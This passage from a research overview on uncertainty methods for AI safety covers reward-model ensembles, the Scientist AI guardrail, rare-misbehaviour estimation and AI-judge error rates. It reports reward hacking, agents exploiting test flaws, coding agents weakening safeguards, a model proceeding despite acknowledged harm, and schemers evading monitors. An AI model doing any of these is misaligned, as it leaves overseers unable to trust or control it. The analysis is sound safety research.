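A large β gives roughly the plain average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score from any model. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to average − variance/(2β), where the variance is the standard deviation squared.

That shortcut can be badly inaccurate when a few models score an answer far lower than the rest. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer 8 and the other two give it 2. The average is 6.8. With β = 0.5, the full formula gives about 2.8, but the shortcut gives 0.4, which is lower than any model's score. The variance estimate is unreliable when there are few models, and with five it is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues also stress that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the reward models' actual uncertainty.

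*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. The reward model's size and starting point mattered most, and most earlier studies might have done better by starting from a model already tuned to score answers. This suggests that improving reward models may be more useful than developing new penalty formulas.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested the disagreement penalty directly. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions, five reward models scored them, and each of six rules used the scores to pick a top answer. Averaging all five models picked a right answer about 2.8 percentage points more often than relying on one. None of the other rules, including the penalty, did reliably better than the plain average, and the best gained only 0.8 points over it. The comparison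 used 120 questions and a model that got only 3% of its answers right, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Longer training exposes a more serious weakness. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from the combined judgments of several evaluators. Its accuracy on mathematics questions rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' reward kept rising. The same thing had happened with a single evaluator. The model seems to have found tricks that worked on all the evaluators.

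*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a less compute-intensive method that needs only one reward model. Common training methods compare each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, so one confusing answer with an extremely high score can dominate what the model learns. The proposed reward model uses conformal prediction to give a range for each score, and training gives less weight to answers with wide ranges. However, the guarantee behind these ranges relies on new cases resembling old ones, and training keeps producing new kinds of answers.

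### Why shared errors defeat the penalty

Each reward model's score has three parts:

score = true quality + error shared by all the models + the model's own error

Averaging the predictions of many models reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Disagreement among the models reflects only variance, so it can't reveal an error they all share.

The penalty can even lead to a worse choice than the plain average would. Suppose answer A has a true quality of 5, but every reward model overrates it by about 3 because the human raters liked its confident tone. Its average score is 8, with a spread of 0.2. Answer B has a true quality of 8, an average score of 8.2 and a spread of 1. B correctly ranks higher on the plain average. With *k* = 1, the penalty lowers A's score to 7.8 and B's to 7.2, so A now ranks higher because the reward models all make a similar error on it.

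Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal whether models share the same error. If three models all give an answer 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with all three overrating it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the two apart. People need outside evidence, such as a correct solution or a careful human review.

Errors that reward models share do more harm when answers are selected for high scores. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, picking the best-scoring of *K* answers inflates its expected score by at most √(2*v* log *K*), where *v* bounds the variability of the error in the models' average score. If *v* is 1, the limit is about 2.6 points for 32 answers and 3.7 points for 1,024. Adding reward models lowers *v*, but not below the level set by their shared error.

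*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result for training. A large enough group of reward models leads to the same result as a perfect reward model if their errors average out to zero, but reward hacking persists if they share errors. The theory supports using reward models with different data and different pretraining. That is expensive, and models that learn from the same human raters may still share the raters' mistakes.

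### Scientist AI and a bound on harm

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would not pursue goals of its own. It would consider many theories about how the world works, give each a probability based on the evidence, and use them to estimate the chance that an action would cause harm. A guardrail would block any action whose estimated risk was above a threshold. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

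Such a guardrail would address one problem from the incidents of 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 sometimes acknowledged a chance of real harm and carried on. Because the guardrail would be separate from the agent, the decision to stop would not depend on whether the agent acts on its own estimate.

The simplest guardrail would average the risk over all the theories, but an average can hide a serious warning:

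| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 0.01% |
| B | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.2% | 40% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.09%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would allow the action. But if theory C is true, the chance of harm is 40%.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues derived bounds that look for theories which are both plausible and pessimistic. One version starts from the fact that evidence rarely turns strongly against the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability given to the true theory never falls below δ times its starting value, however long the system keeps learning. This leads to a bound on the real risk:

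chance of harm under the true theory ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory whose probability is at least δ × (starting probability of the true theory)

Suppose the true theory started with a probability of 10% and the designers accept a 1% chance that the bound fails. The guardrail must then consider every theory with a probability of at least 0.1%. Theory C meets that threshold, so the bound is 40% and the guardrail blocks the action.

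The bound rests on strong assumptions. The true theory must be among those the system considers, and designers need a lower limit on its starting probability. If that limit were one in a million instead of 10%, the cutoff would fall to one in 100 million, and far-fetched theories could block almost any useful action. The system must also calculate the probabilities correctly, and "harm" must mean what people want it to mean. This method would also fail if the theories shared an error. If every theory left out a slow-acting poison, for example, they would all predict that releasing it was safe.

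Exact calculation is impossible for theories as rich as those people use to understand the world, so researchers would train a network to approximate it. AISI describes one approach, GFlowNets, which are trained to produce each theory in proportion to its probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few high-scoring options, so it might produce only theory A. A perfect GFlowNet would produce theory C about twice in 1,000 samples. For a 95% chance of drawing a particular theory with a probability of 0.1%, the guardrail would need about 3,000 samples.

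It is also hard to tell how closely a trained network matches the ideal distribution, because researchers usually can't draw samples from that distribution for comparison. AISI lists this as an open problem. As an example of progress, it cites a 2025 demonstration that used a GFlowNet to update beliefs about decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no rules. These are much simpler than theories in ordinary language about what an AI agent's action might do.

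### Estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour

In 2025 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied how to estimate the chance of failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. In their formulation, which AISI adopts, researchers start with a model and a precise description of the inputs it might receive, then estimate how often its output will have some property.

Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. The first, importance sampling, looks for inputs that lead to the rare output, tests them far more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for the difference. Suppose one input in a million contains a certain phrase. Researchers build a test in which half the inputs contain it, so each such input counts for 0.000002 of a normal one. If 50 of 1,000 test runs fail, all of them with the phrase, the estimate is:

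(50 × 0.000002) ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 10 million

A random test of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly have found no failures. The weakness is the search, because if a second phrase also causes failures and nobody finds it, the estimate will be too low.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how often that activity would reach a level that produces the bad output. Suppose a model misbehaves when some internal value is five standard deviations above its average. If the values follow a bell curve, this happens about three times in ten million. But suppose one input in 10,000 contains a secret trigger that pushes the value past that level half the time. The true rate is then at least one in 20,000, more than 170 times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 ordinary inputs has a 90% chance of missing the trigger, so the researchers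 would probably see no sign of their mistake.

Wu and Hilton estimated how often small language models would produce a particular next word. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. Sabotage is much harder to define, and it may involve hundreds of actions instead of one word.

Another limit is the need for a precise description of the inputs. Developers don't know exactly what users will ask, and attackers will choose unusual requests. If a trigger becomes 1,000 times more common after release, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million can become 1 in 10,000. A scheming model might also look for signs that nobody is watching, and researchers would have to include those signs in the description without knowing what they are.

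AISI also wants researchers to try to construct situations in which a model would behave maliciously. This could be useful even if estimates of the probability of such behavior were poor. A developer who finds one such situation can investigate it, whereas an estimate of one in ten million is little help in deciding what to fix.

### Error rates for tests and AI judges

The simplest improvement to safety testing is to report how much a result could vary by chance. Suppose model A misbehaves in 20 of 400 trials and model B in 12 of 400. Their failure rates are 5% and 3%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, so the test doesn't show that B is safer. Developers can calculate this interval from results they already have, provided the trials are independent. Four hundred variations on the same ten scenarios would give much less information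 than 400 independent trials.

A confidence interval of this kind does not allow for mistakes by the judge. If an AI judge marks the trials, testers also need to know how often it misses bad behaviour and how often it raises false alarms. They can then correct the result:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of 1,000 records of an agent's work. On examples that people have carefully labeled, it catches 80% of bad records and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, which is half the apparent rate.

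The marked examples limit how accurate the correction can be. If the 5% came from 200 harmless records, the real false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, which would put the corrected rate of bad behaviour anywhere from 7.7% down to zero. Chance variation in the 1,000 records matters much less, shifting the share flagged by about 1.7 points either way. In this example, a tester with more money should spend it on marking more harmless records, because running more trials would barely help.

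Testers could instead ask several judges, but judges share errors as reward models do. Afrin and Shihab measure how much a panel is worth with this formula:

effective number of judges = *J* ÷ (1 + (*J* − 1) × ρ)

*J* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In one experiment, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The judges were small reward models, so panels of stronger models from different companies may do better or worse.

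To measure shared errors, testers need a trustworthy answer from outside the panel. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because testers can't tell its mistakes from an error shared by the whole panel. Two outside judges can work if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. Afrin and Shihab tried two judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics questions, which have one right answer, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. There, answers that one judge rated highly tended to get slightly lower scores from the other, so it is hard to see how either could serve as a standard.

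They also devised a guarantee that limits how far a panel can be misled. It held in their test on mathematics questions, but only because its limits were too wide to be useful. They had 80 pairs of answers and estimate that a useful result would take about 100,000. Mathematics answers are easy to check, so a project could realistically collect that many. Collecting 100,000 reliable verdicts on whether an agent deceived its user would take far more work, and experts might disagree about many of them.

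### What fails on long tasks

All four uses become harder when an AI system works as an agent. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that most uncertainty research still deals with single questions and answers, and that the field lacks detailed benchmarks for agents and good ways to describe how uncertainty changes as an agent interacts with people and tools.

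Lin and colleagues measured one such change. At every step, they asked agents for the probability that the whole task would succeed. In HotpotQA, agents had at most six steps to search for facts and answer a question. In ALFWorld, they had at most 50 steps to complete a simulated household task. The table gives the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

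| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

Every model was overconfident late in the task, when a monitor might have its last chance to intervene. This is partly because successful agents often finish early, so the tasks still running near the limit are mostly failures, and the agents didn't lower their estimates enough to reflect this. The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 observations, and the other models are fairly small, so the gap between estimated and actual success may be very different for today's best systems.

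A single score for the whole task would hide this pattern, because Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident early and overconfident late, and the two errors partly cancelled out. Applying the same correction to its estimates at every step made the overall calibration error very small but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

In the household tasks, the number of steps predicted failure better than the agent's own estimate did. The step count had an AUC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.53 for the agent's estimate. For Llama the figures were 0.77 and 0.29. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a monitor that relied on Llama's estimates would have done worse than chance. On the short search tasks, Gemini's estimate predicted failure better than the step count did, so a developer would have to test both on the tasks it cares about.

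Warnings have to be early as well as accurate, because early mistakes were particularly damaging. On average, Qwen3.5-9B made its first error about a third of the way through the household tasks, and Llama a fifth. Both models were about 85% confident in the mistaken action. In around 60% of these cases the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but fewer than one in ten of the tasks succeeded, because too few steps remained.

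The danger of an action also depends on whether anyone can undo it. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. Two agents might be equally likely to fail, but only the one about to send an email may need a human to approve its next step. A monitor therefore needs to estimate how much stopping the agent would help, not just how likely the agent is to fail.

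Long tasks also weaken a guardrail that checks one action at a time. Suppose it allows any action with up to a 0.1% chance of harm. If an agent takes 1,000 such actions and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm can be as high as 63%. Designers could set a limit for the whole task, but they would then have to estimate how the risks of different actions are related.

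### Unfamiliar inputs and unclear requests

A method tuned on one set of cases may fail on another. Lin and colleagues explain that the situations an agent meets late in a task depend on its earlier actions. A correction fitted to early steps may therefore be wrong for later ones, and the standard guarantee for conformal prediction no longer holds. Some versions of conformal prediction tolerate some kinds of change, but they don't directly cover tasks in which every step depends on the whole history.

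In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) think the usual way of describing uncertainty is unsuitable for agents. It separates uncertainty that a model could reduce by learning more from uncertainty that no amount of learning would remove. They show that the definitions conflict even in simple cases. Suppose a system has narrowed its theories down to two, and one says that an event is certain while the other says it is impossible. The system's uncertainty is near its maximum if uncertainty means disagreement among theories, but near its minimum if it means the number of theories left.

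This is a practical problem for a guardrail like Scientist AI, which should refuse an action that might cause a fatal accident, however researchers classify the uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend choosing uncertainty measures that help with the decision the system has to make. One method they mention first checks whether an input is too far from the training data, then checks how uncertain the prediction is. Either check can stop the system from answering.

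Conversation blurs the distinction further. If a user asks when a film came out without naming a country, the uncertainty seems impossible to remove, but the system can remove it by asking which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in one set of Google queries were ambiguous in similar ways. More training wouldn't solve the problem, because only the user knows what they meant. The same applies to an agent that is unsure whether its instructions cover a particular computer.

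Kirchhof and colleagues accept that plain numbers are still better when one automated system passes its uncertainty to another, which is mostly how reward models, guardrails and monitors work. Their criticism therefore applies more to agents that interact with people than to the four uses in this section, but it is still a reason not to expect one number to serve every purpose.

### Which uses are most tractable?

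The four uses need different kinds of progress. For each use, the table lists a problem that long tasks or unfamiliar inputs create, and an experiment that would show whether researchers were overcoming it. The experiments are suggestions based on the evidence above.

| Use | Problem | Useful experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious reward models | Every model may misjudge a new kind of answer in the same way | Train the models from different starting points and measure how many errors they still share |
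| Scientist AI | The theories may all leave out a cause of harm | Build a simulated world with hidden dangers and count the harmful actions the guardrail allows |
| Rare misbehaviour | The number of possible histories grows with every step | Plant known triggers in larger agents and compare the estimated failure rate with the true one |
| Evaluator uncertainty | A judge's error rates may change with new models or late in a task | Have experts mark random records from each new agent and report error rates by stage of the task |

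Evaluator uncertainty looks the most tractable because useful work can start now. Testers can publish confidence intervals using existing methods, and a few thousand records carefully labelled by experts could greatly improve the estimates for a widely used judge. The experts would have to repeat some of the labelling for each new model, and they would still mislabel records in which a model successfully hid its deception. Even so, telling decision-makers that a judge misses a fifth of known cases would inform them better than telling them only that a model passed.

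Work on rare misbehaviour comes next. Researchers can plant a trigger of known frequency in a model, so they can tell whether a new method is improving. But a model that chooses when to misbehave may be very different from one with a planted trigger.

Researchers have studied cautious reward models for several years, and in the small tests so far, plain averaging captures much of the available benefit. Another penalty formula would probably add little. A study of reward models with different pretraining would be more informative but cost much more, and a company that already trains many large models could do it more easily than a university.

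Scientist AI is the least tractable of these proposals in the short term. Its guarantee applies to an ideal calculation, and nobody knows how much of the guarantee would still hold when a neural network approximates that calculation. It could still deserve funding, because a reliable guardrail that didn't depend on an agent's goals would be worth far more than a better confidence interval. The first useful results will probably come from small simulated worlds, where researchers know the true theory and can check whether the bound holds.

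## Which assumptions make researchers rank it differently?

People who accept the same evidence can rank uncertainty work very differently. Most of the gap comes from their assumptions about five things: how much risk comes from honest mistakes rather than deception, whether the ranking covers the whole field or part of it, whether the work would happen in time anyway, whether calibration learned on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones, and whether the advice is for a funder or for a person with particular skills. Changing one of these assumptions can put evaluator uncertainty ahead of deception research, but it is much harder to find one that does the same for uncertainty quantification as a whole.

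### An illustrative calculation

A rough measure of what one more person would add to a field is:

marginal value = benefit ÷ existing effort

Benefit combines importance and tractability, and effort is the number of people already working on the problem. All the numbers in the table are invented to show how the ranking depends on them.

| Work | Benefit | Existing effort | Marginal value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
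| Uncertainty quantification as a whole | 2 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Deception research | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Evaluator uncertainty | 0.5 | 20 | 0.025 |
| Evaluator uncertainty, for someone who fears honest mistakes | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |

By the estimates in the first three rows, adding one person to deception research does twice as much good as adding one to evaluator uncertainty, and 25 times as much as adding one to the field as a whole. Someone who expects honest mistakes to cause most of the harm might raise the benefit of evaluator uncertainty from 0.5 to 2, as in the last row, which would rank it first.

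Evaluator uncertainty and deception research rank equally if the benefit of evaluator uncertainty is 1. Two people who estimate that benefit at 0.7 and 1.4 would therefore give opposite advice, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. Uncertainty quantification as a whole would need a benefit of 50, ten times that of deception research, to rank equally with it.

The formula also gives an estimate of when to stop adding researchers to a topic. At a benefit of 2, evaluator uncertainty stays ahead until about 20 more people have joined, because its marginal value is then 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05. A large funder could reach that point with a single programme. The formula is unreliable for tiny fields. A topic with one researcher and a benefit of 0.1 would tie for first place, but it may have only one researcher because work on it doesn't produce useful results.

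### Honest mistakes or deception

In *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?*, mariushobbhahn (2022), a doctoral student in Bayesian machine learning, described choosing the subject for its relevance to AI safety and then losing confidence in it, partly because measuring how misaligned an advanced system is would not make it aligned. In a later overview, *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, the student expected the biggest long-run risks, though not necessarily the most likely ones, to come from deception and from models that learn the wrong goals in training. Other approaches, such as studying how networks work internally, seemed to the student better suited to these risks.

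The point about measurement is weaker than it looks, because a developer who could reliably detect that a system was misaligned could decide not to release it. The system would still be misaligned, but it would do much less harm.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) puts much more weight on honest mistakes. It considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and assumes the agents are not trying to sabotage that research. The research is supposed to estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly overconfident, because much of the research involves judgments that people can't check well. Training agents on human approval also tends to leave the errors that human reviewers miss.

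Papers that are each correct can still lead to a wrong conclusion together if they share a mistaken assumption. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and a careful reader still sees a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers are uninformative and the chance of scheming is still 50%, so the overall chance is about 5%, roughly 3,000 times the first figure.

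The argument should also appeal to researchers who think most of the risk comes from deception. It concerns mistakes an evaluator makes when estimating whether a model is scheming, so these researchers can still see a high benefit in quantifying the evaluator's uncertainty.

Investigations of real incidents should influence both camps' priorities. If most serious incidents turn out to involve a false belief, and the agents stop once somebody corrects it, honest mistakes deserve more weight. If agents keep going after the correction, or hide what they did, deception and bad motives deserve more. The 2026 incidents included both kinds. But counting incidents would overstate the share of honest mistakes, because successful deception doesn't produce an incident report. Experiments that try to create deceptive models can partly correct for this. If a model kept a hidden goal through several rounds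 of safety training, that should worry even people who now fear mistakes more.

### The whole field or a part of it

Some of the disagreement is about labels. *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety* suggests that probably fewer than 1% of AI safety researchers should work on Bayesian machine learning. Yet in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) planned to spend about two-thirds of a talk on getting numerical safety guarantees from Bayesian posteriors, the probabilities of theories given the evidence. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he explains that the stakes make it particularly important to pursue the strongest possible guarantees.

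The student and Bengio reach seemingly opposite verdicts mostly because they are discussing different projects. The student's complaints are largely about Bayesian versions of ordinary neural networks, which need more compute and often do no better than simple ensembles. Bengio wants Bayesian reasoning for the Scientist AI guardrail.

One objection in *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety* does apply to both. The paper predicts that advanced AI will be a messy patchwork of modules, and points out that a system built from Bayesian parts need not behave in a Bayesian way as a whole. A guardrail with a sound guarantee could lose that guarantee in the same way, for example if another module gave the guardrail an incomplete description of the action.

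Funders also select parts of the field, as AISI did with its three requests for work on probabilistic methods. Someone could rate all three requests highly and still give the whole field the middling score it got from respondents to the 2025 survey.

Supporters and critics could easily test how much of their dispute is about what "uncertainty quantification" covers. Both groups would rate the same short list of projects, such as measuring a deception monitor's error rate or developing another method for spotting wrong answers to trivia questions. Similar ratings would mean that they had been using the term for different things. If the ratings were still far apart, the disagreement would be about risk or about who else would do the work.

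### Would the work happen anyway, and in time?

Critics tend to assume that universities and companies will do the useful work without alignment money, and Wei Dai's argument about visible problems is a reason to leave it to them. Company safety work is growing. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of the July incident involving Hugging Face. The figure is a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, and it doesn't show how much of the increase went to uncertainty quantification.

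Work that happens anyway can still arrive too late. According to the overview of Bayesian methods, these methods tend to lag several years behind the leading models. Suppose companies replace their best model every year and a new uncertainty method takes three years to adapt. The method will always be three generations behind, however many people work on it. This delay is a reason to fund the engineers who adapt methods, or to prefer methods that don't change the model at all, such as measuring a monitor's error rate.

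The best evidence on this assumption is how long companies take to use a published method in their safety decisions. If the leading companies started publishing their monitors' error rates without outside funding, a funder could reasonably leave that work to them. It would be hard to argue that the work was about to happen anyway if they kept releasing new agents for another two years without publishing those rates.

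### Research by AI agents

AI agents could do some of the work too, and they are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents used at the company completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increases don't measure improved ability alone. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs and serves models.

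Calibration should be among the easier topics to hand over to AI agents, because a computer can score it whenever the answers are known. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, argue that the time people spend on well-specified problems takes time from vaguer ones that need human judgment more. They asked nine Claude agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

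In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents try to train ten failures out of small models. One was "concealing uncertainty", which means answering confidently instead of signalling what the model does not know. For this failure, the agents tried to raise scores on tests of calibration and abstention. Their top method also beat the untrained model on a set of science questions kept out of the search, and the same kind of check succeeded for the other nine failures. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the project paid human researchers for ideas.

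The human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was unfair to the humans, because they could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of failure at once, and AI auditors rated its behaviour in conversation. The best version that passed the other checks closed 42.5% of the gap to a perfect rating on concealing uncertainty and 22.9% on deception. This is some evidence that concealed uncertainty is easier to train away than deception, at least when an auditor can recognise it.

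Automation reduces the need for human researchers wherever a good benchmark exists. Some deception research also has good benchmarks, so automation isn't a reason to move people from calibration to deception research in general. In the experiments on small models, the agents also improved scores on MASK, which a computer can run as easily as a calibration test. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to become the design of tests that agents can improve on without exploiting flaws in them. Their own agents exploited several such flaws. On mathematics problems, for example, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct.

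Bowkis and colleagues give the main argument for keeping people involved, which is that agents are hardest to trust on tasks with no reliable score, such as judging what an honesty test implies about a model in use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If agents produce more safety results while testers become less sure what the agents can do, evaluator uncertainty matters more. The agents may also need supervision while they do this work. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

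Uneven automation could change the ranking. Suppose agents triple the effort on deception but raise the effort on evaluator uncertainty by only half, because that work needs more expert labelling. With the original benefits, the marginal values become 5 ÷ 300 and 0.5 ÷ 30, both about 0.017, so deception research loses its lead even though nobody's view of the risks has changed.

How quickly people leave calibration to agents should depend on results from production models, which are mixed so far. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' top ideas with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, which could have been chance. In the other project, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. A similar result for calibration alone would give people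 who develop calibration methods a good reason to change topic.

### Does calibration carry over to questions nobody can check?

Supporters who expect calibration to carry over to tasks people can't check can count progress on factual questions as progress on oversight of very advanced AI, while sceptics will see it mainly as a product improvement. Optimists hope that training on a wider range of checkable tasks will improve performance on the rest. Bowkis and colleagues reply that the usual examples of success, such as good writing, come from tasks where people can recognise a good result. For tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong, nobody can measure directly whether the training carried over.

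Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that variety in training matters. Their agents normally had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. When one team had to improve on only a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. The method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection test, and on a third it made the model worse (−11.9%).

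In the successful case, calibration transferred to science questions with known answers, so the result shows only that calibration can carry over between subjects where answers can be checked. The work by Yax and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it would carry over further, because the signal that transferred in their models was the consistency of the answers, which doesn't detect confident errors.

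Researchers can get closer to the real problem with substitutes that have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only experts can judge, and research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training cutoff. Researchers could calibrate a model on non-experts' labels, then compare its confidence with experts' verdicts. If the two roughly match, sceptics should become more hopeful. If the model is badly overconfident, supporters should stop treating ordinary calibration work as preparation for harder questions.

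Failing this test would be more informative than passing it, because the gap between a non-expert and an expert may be much smaller than the gap between an expert and a future AI system. A model could pass and still be badly calibrated where nobody can check it. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing how well agents predict sets of related events, which is closer to the skill needed for the ten papers that share a theory.

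### Advice for a funder or for a researcher

The replies to mariushobbhahn show that people with similar doubts about a field can reasonably make different choices. mariushobbhahn, a doctoral student, wanted to move towards other safety projects within the doctorate. One researcher who had entered Bayesian deep learning for the same reason shared the doubts but saw good reasons to continue. The researcher argued that nobody knows which techniques will matter next, that knowledge of statistics will still be useful after today's best systems are replaced, and that a doctorate trains people for a career without fixing what they will work on. This researcher had turned to searching huge numbers of possible inputs for dangerous failures, which uses many of the same skills.

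Another researcher agreed that Bayesian inference had little to offer at the time and that the existing approximations worked poorly. They stayed in the field because they thought it could eventually give deep learning new abilities and that somebody should explore that possibility. They recommended smaller problems where measurements guide decisions, such as industrial experiments, because they thought large companies had the design of large models under control. A third person disagreed with the student's premise and thought uncertainty estimates could be fairly important for alignment, because some safety proposals use confidence thresholds to avoid catastrophic errors.

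Only the reply about thresholds gives an alignment funder a direct reason to pay for uncertainty research. The other replies are mainly reasons for a particular person to stay in the field, or for the research community to diversify its research. *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety* also treats the field as a hedge, which would become more valuable if larger neural networks stopped getting better at handling new situations. The rapid progress of AI research agents since the paper was published makes that hedge look less valuable.

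Skill can change which area a researcher should choose. Under the illustrative numbers, someone more than twice as productive in evaluator uncertainty as in deception research should choose evaluator uncertainty, even at the lower benefit of 0.5. Staying in general uncertainty research would make sense only if they were more than 25 times as productive there. A twofold advantage is plausible for someone with several years of training in statistics, but a 25-fold advantage would be extraordinary.

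A funder doesn't have to match its priorities to one person's skills, but it can only fund people who apply or are willing to switch. If it receives five excellent proposals on evaluator uncertainty and one weak proposal on deception, the weak one may do less good even though deception is the more valuable field. A funder should therefore take the quality of applications into account when allocating money. A researcher can compare their own ability in the two areas by spending a few months on a small project in each and asking experienced people in both to judge the results.
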